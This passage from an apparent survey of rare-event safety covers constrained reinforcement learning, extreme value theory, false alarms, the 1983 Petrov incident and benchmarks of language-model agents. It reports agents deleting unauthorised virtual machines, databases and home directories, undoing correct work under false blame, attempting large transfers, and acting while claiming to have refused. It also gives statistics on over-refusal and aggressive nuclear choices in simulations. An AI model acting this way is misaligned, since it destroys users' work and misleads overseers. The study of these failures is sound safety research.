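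*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the harm estimated by two established constrained algorithms with the average harm over 1,000 real episodes. The estimates were consistently too low, which can make a high-reward action look safe when it is not.

A method called MICE keeps a memory of states where harm occurred. It compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in memory and adds a larger penalty the closer they are. It lowers the penalty when estimates of harm are too high and raises it when they are too low.

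Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, with six training runs of 10 million steps for each method. In four tasks, a robot had to reach a goal or circle an area without entering forbidden zones. In the other four, a simulated body had to run without exceeding a speed limit. The limit on total harm was 25 per episode. The baselines included CPO, which limits average harm, a version of the Lagrangian method that adjusts its penalty for harm more smoothly, and Sauté RL, which shows the system how much more harm it can cause before reaching the limit. MICE kept average harm within the limit throughout training on the running tasks and reduced violations on the navigation tasks, with rewards similar to or better than the baselines'. Gao and colleagues report these results as curves of average harm, which do not show the share of episodes that exceeded the limit.

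Adding a constant to every estimate worked less well. It lowered the reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Using the higher of two separately learned estimates reduced the bias but did not remove it.

MICE stores unsafe states from the previous round of training, so its memory contains only harm that has already happened. This suits a robot that often enters forbidden zones, but if a disaster occurs once in 100,000 decisions, the memory would usually be empty. Gao and colleagues suggest filling it from existing records when unsafe experience is impractical to collect. A designer could also keep the rarest entries permanently.

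### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses fairly large values to estimate how likely much larger ones are. It starts from a theorem about how far losses exceed a threshold u. For a wide range of distributions, if u is high enough,

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ measures the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ measures how slowly the chance of an excess falls as its size grows. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

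Suppose 500 of 10,000 training runs cause more than 10 units of harm, and σ is 5. The shape affects the estimated chance of extreme harm far more than the estimated chance of moderately large harm.

| Shape ξ | Chance of harm above 30 | Chance of harm above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| 0.2 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 3,900 |

With 500 excesses and a true shape of 0.2, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.05. With 20 excesses it is roughly 0.27, which is too large to rule out any row of the table.

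The fitted curve also gives the average harm in the worst runs, the measure of tail risk used earlier. If s is the share of runs above the threshold divided by the share of worst runs the designer cares about, the estimate is

u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

For the worst 0.1% of runs, s is 0.05/0.001 = 50. With a shape of 0.2, the average harm in those runs is about 53. This estimate uses all 500 runs above the threshold, whereas a direct average would use only the ten worst.

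*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) made this estimate usable for training neural networks. Its method calculates the effect of every policy parameter at once. An earlier method had to change each parameter separately and recalculate the tail, which is impractical for a large network. A statistical test chooses the threshold, because one set too low includes losses that don't fit the curve and one set too high leaves too few losses to fit. If no threshold passes, the algorithm uses the direct average of the worst runs instead. The paper tested the method on hedging, in which a trader tries to offset possible financial losses. At every training sample size tested, the policies behaved much like conventionally trained ones in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios.

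*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the fitted tail to set a safety margin. Its algorithm, EVO, requires average harm plus the margin to stay within the limit. For example, if the tail has a shape of 0.2 and a scale of 5, a margin that covers 90% of the excesses is about 14.6. If the limit is 25, the policy must keep its average harm below about 10.4. EVO also replays steps more often when their reward or harm is extreme.

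EVO was tested on the same tasks as MICE, with the same limit of 25 and the same number of steps and training runs. In the navigation tasks, EVO's average harm started above the limit, soon fell within it and stayed there. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout. CPO exceeded the limit in one of the goal tasks, and WCSAC, which uses a bell curve to limit tail risk, exceeded it in a circling task and a running task. Harm under the ordinary Lagrangian method swung widely and often exceeded the limit.

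Gao and colleagues combined reward and violation rate into one normalised score, so readers can't determine the violation rate from the score alone. EVO scored highest on seven of the eight tasks, and Sauté RL beat it on the other by 0.214 to 0.213. In the goal task where CPO broke the limit, EVO scored 0.275 and CPO 0.175. Training took eleven and a half hours for CPO and about half an hour longer for EVO.

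These results are good evidence that a margin based on the tail helps when harm is frequent and varies in size, but much weaker evidence about rare disasters, because a robot in these tasks can enter a forbidden zone many times in one episode. The tail fit was also poor where extreme and ordinary losses were close together. EVO reuses old experience by multiplying each recorded loss by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same action. This keeps the average right but changes the sizes of the losses. If an action that caused a loss of 40 becomes half as likely, the tail fit treats it as a loss of 20 instead of a loss of 40 that happens half as often.

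A language model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a million attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory to test for such failures before release. They estimated the probability of compliance for each request in a small test set, fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale, and extended it to larger numbers of requests. For example, suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 requests and one in 10,000 among 1,000 requests. The line then predicts a highest probability of about one in 460 among 10,000 requests and one in 60 among 100,000.

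When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Over the same tests, 34% of their forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Unlike counting failures, their method can use a test set with no failures, because it measures how close each request came to one. But it assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the ones users will send.

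### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues searched for failures by training a network to predict how likely an agent is to fail from each starting position. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so they used failures from earlier in its training, when it was weaker. They then drew many starting positions at random and tested the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, repeating this until it failed.

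| Measure | Driving, random testing | Driving, guided search | Humanoid, random testing | Humanoid, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Random testing took about 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Estimating the failure rate took more episodes than finding one failure because the tests had to cover every way the agent could fail. Uesato and colleagues chose dangerous starting positions more often, then used importance weights to correct the estimate for this oversampling. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of correction to long sequences of decisions, using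 several sampling rules at once to cover different kinds of failure.

The search can also help developers choose between policies. After 500,000 random tests of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had never failed, so the tests couldn't show which of those was safest. With the same budget, choosing by guided testing gave a version over three times as reliable as choosing by random testing. Developers can also train the agent on the failures they find, but retrying only the positions that caused failures in training may miss the remaining failures, and in one case it found none of them.

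The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. This is plausible for a humanoid that loses its balance. It's less plausible for a software agent that learns to bypass a restriction only once it becomes more capable, because its weaker versions would provide no examples of that failure.

### Disasters of a new kind

Importance weights correct for how often simulated disasters occur, but not for errors in how the simulator represents them. Suppose a simulator represents pump failure as a sudden jump in vibration, while real pumps first become slightly warmer over several days. A monitor trained in that simulator can learn to detect the jump perfectly and still miss every real failure. Adding more simulated failures would make it rely more heavily on the wrong feature. The experiments with EVO, MICE and the guided search trained and tested their agents in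 the same simulators, so they cannot show whether the agents learned features that matter outside those simulators. Li and Okhrin used recorded traffic, but calculated the harm with a formula.

Fitting a tail has a similar limitation. In the example with a shape of 0.2, the fitted curve puts the chance of harm above 1,000 at about 1 in 2 billion. Suppose the ordinary losses come from misjudging distances, but there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the car's sensors all fail at full speed and cause harm above 1,000. The real chance is then about 2,000 times the estimate. There is a 99% chance that a record of 10,000 runs would include no such failure, so the curve could fit the whole record and still be wrong by that much.

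The extrapolation is more reasonable when large and small losses have the same cause. A car that often follows too closely will have many near misses, some minor collisions and a few serious ones, so the common events provide some information about the rare ones. Engineers can support this assumption with knowledge of how the system works, but they cannot confirm it from the fitted curve.

Developers can partly test whether a system avoids kinds of disaster it wasn't trained on. They can leave one kind out of training, such as every crash caused by worn brakes, and then measure whether the system avoids it. If the system fails, training it on more copies of the other crashes is unlikely to help. The test covers only kinds of disaster that somebody thought to simulate, so passing it doesn't show that the system would avoid others.

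## What do systems learn when most alarms are false?

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a real event happens in one period out of 100,000. A detector sounds the alarm in 99% of periods with a real event and in 0.1% of periods without one. Over 100,000 periods, it gives 0.99 true alarms on average and about 100 false ones, so the probability that any one alarm is real is

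0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. If each period is a day, a false alarm comes about every three years and a real event about every 274 years. An operator who works there for 30 years will hear about 11 false alarms and has only a 10% chance of facing a real event.

Catching every real event would raise the probability that an alarm is real only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would raise it to about 50%. Adding a second detector with the original error rates would raise it to 91% when both sound, provided that their errors are independent. If one fault can set off both detectors, the second alarm raises the probability much less.

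### Two opposite lessons

Suppose an unnecessary response causes a loss of 1, a missed event causes a loss of M, and a response always prevents the event. The table gives the average loss over 100,000 periods for three simple policies.

| Loss from a missed event (M) | Never respond | Respond to every alarm | Respond in every period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 99,999 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 99,999 |
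| 1 million | 1 million | 10,100 | 99,999 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 1 million | 99,999 |

The best policy is to ignore every alarm when M is below about 101, and to respond to every alarm when M is between about 101 and about 10 million. Above about 10 million, the system should respond even without an alarm, because the detector misses one real event in a hundred.

A developer can accidentally train a system never to respond or always to respond. A system that ignores every alarm is right in 99.999% of periods, while one that follows every alarm is right in only 99.9%, so training for accuracy teaches the system to ignore alarms. A developer who sets M at 100 million to avoid this gets a system that never stops responding.

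Trial and error can go wrong even if the developer chooses M well. At M = 1,000, the system should respond to every alarm, but there is a 37% chance that the first 100 alarms are all false. Each response then loses 1 and brings no visible benefit. If the system learns from this to ignore alarms, only a missed event can correct it, and if that event is irreversible, the correction comes too late.

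### Limiting one kind of error

Neyman–Pearson training lets a designer avoid choosing M. The designer sets a limit α on one error rate, and the system minimises the other:

minimise Pr(no alarm | real event) subject to Pr(alarm | no event) ≤ α

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the best rule for this problem in 1933. It sounds the alarm when the evidence x satisfies

Pr(x | real event) / Pr(x | no event) > k

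where k is just large enough to keep the false-alarm rate at α. In practice, a developer can train a classifier to score the evidence, then choose a cut-off using harmless cases held back from training. Neither error rate depends on how common real events are, so a developer who trains on balanced data does not have to correct the odds afterwards.

Suppose the detector in the example scores each period. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when nothing is happening and on 5.42 during a real event. The designer can move the cut-off for raising an alarm.

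| False alarms allowed | Real events detected | Chance that an alarm is real | Value of M that justifies this cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 790,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 12,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95.5% | 9% | 420 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 87.5% | 47% | 22 |

The last column shows that a limit on one error still implies a relative weight for the other, as a limit on harm does in constrained optimisation. A designer who allows one false alarm in 1,000 acts as if a miss were 12,600 times as bad as a false alarm. If real events were ten times as common, the same cut-off would imply that a miss was 1,260 times as bad.

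A designer who fears an irreversible miss would want to limit misses, but that limit is very hard to check. As in the earlier calibration tests, confirming a detection rate above 99% takes 299 successes in a row, and 299 real events take about 30 million periods to occur. Confirming a false-alarm rate below 0.1% takes only 2,995 quiet periods without an alarm. The designer can therefore usually guarantee a limit on false alarms but not on misses, which matter more. Even the false-alarm guarantee holds only if the quiet periods in the test resemble those in which the detector will work.

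### Responses that hide whether the alarm was true

When a system responds to an alarm and prevents a disaster, it also removes the evidence that the alarm was right. The example has about 100 real events in 10 million periods. If the system responds to every alarm and each response works, its record will contain about 10,100 alarms that no disaster followed, and one disaster that came without an alarm. A learner that ignores the effect of the responses will infer that disasters happen only when there is no alarm.

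Sometimes an inspection can show whether an alarm was real. If a monitor pauses a pump, a mechanic can open the pump and look for a worn bearing. When inspection can't settle the question, the system could leave a random 1% of alarms unanswered to see what happens. In the example, this means ignoring about 101 alarms, of which one on average is real. That may be acceptable for a bank's card fraud alarms, but not for a hospital's heart alarms.

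When a system wrongly ignores an alarm, the disaster that follows reveals the mistake. But a needless response looks the same afterwards as a necessary one, because no disaster follows either. Feedback from ordinary use may therefore never correct a system that is too cautious, and it can correct one that is not cautious enough only after a disaster.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and soon reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that had to validate such warnings. He judged the alarm false, and no missiles arrived.

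Sunlight on high clouds above a missile base in Montana probably caused the false alarm, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001). The satellite viewed the base from a low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and the satellite lined up, and the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

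The designers had already given up some detection to avoid false alarms. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, infer that the satellites used one of two infrared wavelengths at which the Earth looks dark. A missile becomes visible only at a height of 10 to 15 km at the shorter wavelength and 30 to 40 km at the longer one, so the satellites missed roughly the first minute of a flight. This is the same trade-off as raising a detector's cut-off, and it did not prevent a false alarm from a cause nobody had foreseen.

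A detail of an alarm can be evidence that the alarm is false. Petrov believed that an American attack would be massive, but the system reported only five missiles, and he knew that it was new and had flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, that one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, and that half of all false alarms would show so few. The report of five missiles then lowers the chance of a real attack from 1% to about 0.02%.

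A trained system would have had trouble learning this, because its data would have contained no nuclear attacks whose size it could compare with that of false alarms. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) warns that data from nuclear crises is so scarce that a system trained on other crises may miss or misread the signals. Petrov relied on his knowledge of war and of new equipment, which the satellite's signal did not contain.

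Either mistake could have contributed to an irreversible loss. A false confirmation might have led to a nuclear strike on a country that had not attacked, and dismissing a real attack would have cost Soviet leaders part of the little time they had. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) shows that the leaders could respond to a validated alarm without launching immediately. They could send a preliminary command that made a launch order possible, and the military command would then normally wait until it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

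Soviet planners could wait because they expected part of their force to survive. In one document that Podvig cites, the assumption was that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would remain after an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets. The leaders could therefore have retaliated even after missing a warning, although that would not have saved the people under the first missiles. This arrangement gave them option value, because they could prepare to respond and still change their minds. When the chance of an attack is 1%, making a minor, reversible preparation and then checking again is much better than ignoring the warning or launching.

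Independent evidence helped resolve other false alarms. In November 1979, somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. Forden and colleagues report that the raw satellite data showed no launches. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American submarine missile. Russia's satellites could show that the United States had launched no land-based missiles, but they could not rule out a submarine attack. After Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both satellites at once.

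### An experiment modelled on Petrov's decision

In *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate research project, Tao recreated the conflict between an alarm and the other evidence. 113 people read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

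Some participants also saw a risk assessment that Tao had written for the experiment and attributed to a specialised AI. The AI was reliable in the first four crises for one group, but gave another group an absurdly high warning in one low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI reported a 67% chance of attack and recommended a nuclear strike.

| Group | People who launched in the fifth crisis | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
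|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% | 90% | 40% |

Among people who had seen the AI fail once, only 9.1% launched. Four good predictions led many people to trust a warning that the visible evidence did not support, and one obvious failure removed this effect. Both language models also launched less often after the AI had failed. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches after reliable advice, its explanation was that the indicators themselves looked dangerous, with no mention of the AI.

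The human percentages come from small samples (11 of 35 people with the reliable AI, 3 of 34 without AI, and 4 of 44 who had seen the AI fail). Tao ran each language model only ten times per condition, for 60 runs in all, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's rate of 40% is about 12% to 74%. Tao did not vary the wording of the prompts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. Most of the human participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human, so participants may have been deferring to advice in general.

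The final crisis also tested only whether people would trust an unsupported warning. Those who had seen the AI fail were right to distrust it, but they might have distrusted a well-founded warning too. A training exercise that contains only false alarms could teach operators to ignore all alarms, so it should also include real ones that are hard to recognise.

### The nuclear simulations of 2026

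Several recent studies have put newer models in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats, and three games reached full strategic nuclear war.

In two of those three, the final step came from a random accident that Payne had built into the simulation, which replaced the model's choice with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded but limited nuclear campaign in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war. Payne reports this in the text, but the summary figures still show GPT-5.2 reaching strategic war in 14% of its games, and the paper describes the model as willing to go that far. Critics have reasonably objected to counting an accident as a choice. If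 only deliberate choices count, GPT-5.2's figure is zero, although its choices were still extremely aggressive, and Gemini made the only decision to start an all-out war.

Payne's games do not test false alarms, because an accident in this simulation is a real action that nobody intended, whereas a false alarm reports an action that never happened. *Age of LLM* (2026) came closer, with a strategy game in which a signal can warn a player of an incoming nuclear attack. The signal never appeared in the recorded matches because it required the player to have an enemy missile silo in view, so the losing player in all 46 nuclear matches had no warning, true or false.

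Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models about 76 escalation scenarios, changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They did not compare true warnings with false ones. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, nearly always a threat. When the researchers asked each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The prompt's language can also matter. In one scenario in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. A system's answers would have to depend much less on details that are not evidence, such as the prompt's language, before anyone could measure how it responds to weak evidence.

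### Agents that undo correct work

False alarms for software agents are often less dramatic. For example, a colleague says that the agent's last change broke something, and the agent has to decide whether to reverse it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks. In about half, the agent inherited correct work and saved evidence supporting it. In the rest, the agent did the work and checked it. The agent then received a message or file incorrectly attributing a later problem to the work, without saying what to change.

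The agent could never see the facts that would settle the matter, which were in places like another company's dashboard. It could find evidence in favour of the existing work but could not disprove the accusation. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing information. In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed an approved security certificate for a fault. The researchers then simulated 60 secure connections to the website, which all succeeded if the agent had left the certificate in place and all failed if it had removed it.

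The researchers ran 14 models in Claude Code, a program that lets a model work with files and commands. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, damaging correct work in 12.5% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2%, and MiniMax-M2.7, the worst, in 60.1%. The surrounding software also affected the damage rate. Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, a similar program.

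Agents often had the evidence they needed. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, then removed it anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 fully used the available evidence in 93% of its runs but still did damage in 8% of those runs. Agents were slightly worse at using evidence about work they had just checked than about work they had inherited. When the accusation was in the project's own background files, they accepted it and damaged the work in 39.7% of runs.

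Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. One was a written rule against reversing or deleting verified work without new evidence that the agent can check in the workspace. The other two block destructive commands until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms the command a second time. The simpler one applies to every destructive command, while the other applies only when the agent's recent behaviour suggests that it has accepted a false accusation or overlooked evidence.

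| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent accepted blame | Runs in which it damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on all destructive commands | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

This is a large improvement for a written rule, but every accusation in the test was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have scored perfectly. The rule also accepts only evidence in the workspace, so it could make an agent reject a true accusation whose proof is on someone else's dashboard. Mao and colleagues leave true accusations to future work.

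The rule's value depends on how often accusations are true. If one accusation in 100 is true, then at the measured rates the rule would prevent damage in about 28 of the 99 false cases and block at most one necessary repair. If half are true, it would prevent damage in about 14 cases per 100 and might block up to 50 necessary repairs. Before deciding how much evidence to require, a developer therefore needs to know how often accusations are true and how much worse a missed fault is than an unnecessary reversal.

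### Testing action and restraint together

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *AgentAbstain*, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other differs in a single detail that makes the request wrong, unsafe or impossible to justify, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but give contradictory rebooking instructions. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that decides at random whether to act can't expect to score above 25%.

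Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired score of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should hold back.

| Model | Passed when it should act | Passed when it should hold back | Passed both tasks in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
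| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

The first two models have the same paired score but make different mistakes, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 17 that did better at holding back than at acting. A test of completed tasks alone would favour Gemini 3 Flash, which acted wrongly far more often. Newer models in the Claude and Gemini families improved mainly by holding back more accurately, while those in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at holding back, so the two abilities don't have to improve together. All 17 models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, which may score differently.

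Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average paired score of 28%. In these cases, as in Petrov's, one source raises an alarm and another gives reason to doubt it. In tasks where the problem appeared only after the agent had started work, 74% of the failures to hold back came after a tool had already shown the agent the problem.

The models were no more careful when an action would change something, refusing 63% of the tasks that asked for a change and 62% of those that asked only for information. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, they acted and then claimed to have refused. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

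Unlike ordinary work, these tests contain equal numbers of tasks that call for action and restraint. Suppose an agent should hold back on one request in 1,000, and every failure to act in the benchmark counts as unnecessary restraint. At the average rates, the agent would fail to carry out about 194 of the 999 legitimate requests and would have a 59% chance of holding back on the remaining one. Only about one in 330 of its refusals would be justified. Users would have good reason to treat its refusals as false alarms, and might then override a justified one.

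### People who approve everything

Asking a person to confirm risky actions moves the base-rate problem from the agent to the person. Waghmare and Sufi's software would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run. If one run in 10,000 contained an attack and the software always caught it, a reviewer would see nearly 16,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

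A careful reviewer would also approve more than 99.99% of those requests, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention. An employer can test their attention by occasionally adding a dangerous request that the system will not carry out and counting how many reviewers refuse it. This also gives reviewers practice with dangerous requests, which they would otherwise almost never see. Tao's result suggests that even one memorable failure can make people check more carefully, though it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

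A system can prevent more harm by flagging fewer actions for human review. Suppose one system flags about 200 actions a day, including every dangerous one, and its tired reviewer reads one in ten. Another flags about five a day and misses a fifth of the dangerous ones, but its reviewer reads them all. If reviewers recognise every danger they read about, the first system stops 10% of dangerous actions and the second stops 80%. The second system needs a good way to choose which actions to flag, and its designers must accept that no person will review some dangerous actions.

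Reviewers also need time and information, or their approval adds little judgement to the decision. Messmer notes that the American Patriot missile defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were involved. The operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that selects targets, reportedly did not have enough time to check its recommendations.

American officers dealt with repeated alarms more successfully in 1980. A faulty computer chip made their screens show two attacking missiles, then none, then 200. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, many officers took this less seriously than the false alarm of the previous November. Their procedure still required a conference to assess the threat. The conference members checked the raw data from the warning systems and found no missiles. They could do this without believing the alarm or committing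 to an irreversible response.

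## What have developers trained into language-model agents, and how well has it worked?

In April 2026, a language-model agent deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS. In July 2026, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted home directories, the folders that hold a person's files and settings.

While simulating its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that family, OpenAI found a case that shows how such a loss can happen. A user had authorised the agent to delete remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software) 1, 2 and 3. The agent looked for those names in one place and did not find them. Without asking, it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, shut down the programs running on them and forcibly removed their working folders. It stopped when the user objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

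When an agent can't find a name, the setback is usually minor, and trying something else often gets the job done. In this case, the agent had permission to delete one set of machines, couldn't find them by name, and deleted another set without permission.

### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training meant to keep the agent from deleting or overwriting people's work. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.) A harmless-sounding request can lead to a dangerous command. An agent told to "clean the folder" might run a command that deletes the whole folder, or one that deletes every file Git isn't tracking. Git can't restore untracked files because it has no copy of them. An agent told to "reset the branch" might discard all the user's uncommitted edits or overwrite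 colleagues' work in the shared copy of the project.

OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. To train against this, it added a simulated user to reinforcement learning that made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and it rewarded the agent if it did not revert them during the run. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program so that the model would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

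Without the extra reward, the user's edits would have no value in an environment that resets after each run. The simulated user can also create conflicts as often as the developers want, even if they would be rare in ordinary training.

But a fixed bonus has the same weakness as a fixed penalty, because a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. Suppose the agent earns 1 for finishing the task and an extra r for leaving the edits alone. If reverting them would raise its chance of finishing from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent would gain 0.3 in expected reward and lose r, so it leaves the edits alone only if r is above 0.3. On a harder task, where reverting would raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.9, r would have to be above 0.8.

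The reward also depends on who made a change, not on whether the change can be recovered. A user can easily recover an edit committed to Git, but not a file that Git never tracked. By OpenAI's description, the agent earns the reward for preserving either one. An agent trained this way learns that whatever a person has just changed is probably valuable. That is a sensible inference, but it doesn't help the agent recognize the value of a folder of photographs that nobody has opened for a year.

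OpenAI also limits what an agent can access. By default, Codex on a user's own computer can edit only the files in the current project and has no network access. In the cloud, it runs in an isolated container. These settings should prevent an agent working on one project from deleting a home directory. However, users can approve commands that run outside these limits, and the limits don't protect the project itself.

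### Two scores for the same test

OpenAI then built a test in which the agent must complete a task without overwriting edits and data that testers have put in its way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each model. The first measures only whether the agent avoided overwriting anything it shouldn't have. The second also requires the agent to do the task correctly. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these scores by subtraction, assuming both are shares of runs.

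| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task | Avoided overwriting but failed the task | Overwrote something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

An agent that does nothing would get a perfect 1.00 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The second measure therefore shows how much of a model's safety record comes from runs in which it also did something useful, which is about half for all four models.

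The second measure also has a flaw, because it scores an overwritten file and a harmless failure as zero. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie at 0.44, but Sol overwrote files in about 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, an increase of about two-fifths. GPT-5.5 therefore did better if an overwrite is any worse than a harmless failure, and it should count as much worse when nobody can recover the work. OpenAI describes Sol as still strong at avoiding overwrites and only slightly below GPT-5.5, which is a fair description of the scores but plays down the increase in damage.

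Part of that rise may come from a change in the instructions. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging them to be careful about overwriting. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to meet a high standard without those prompts, while also making them more autonomous. GPT-5.5's score of 0.88 may therefore partly reflect prompts that Sol did not get. If so, the result is fairly encouraging for training, because Sol kept most of the protection without a reminder and would also keep it in products whose developers never thought to write one. Testing each model with and without the prompts would show whether this is the case, but OpenAI gives only one pair of scores per model.

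Making agents more autonomous may also have undermined efforts to keep them from doing damage. OpenAI found that, in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. An agent that has learned to finish jobs without interrupting anyone is less likely to ask which virtual machines the user meant.

### Asking before acting

A confirmation policy is a written set of rules about when an agent must get the user's approval before acting. OpenAI trains its models to follow two of them. One covers high-risk actions across its platform, and developers can write the other for their own products. A shop might want its agent to ask before every refund, while a programmer might let an agent delete temporary files without asking. Because the model reads the policy as text, OpenAI can change it without retraining. Elkan kept costs separate from learned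 probabilities for the same reason.

The GPT-5.6 card includes a test of how well models ask for confirmation while operating a computer. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.94. These are good scores, but an agent with an independent 2% chance of failing to ask before each purchase would have a 64% chance of making at least one unapproved purchase over 50 purchases.

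OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a harder test. Agents worked in realistic versions of email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, different files or accounts looked alike, and the permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which users get by default. It tested each model with and without this policy. The table shows how often, in percent, two of the models caused each kind of harm.

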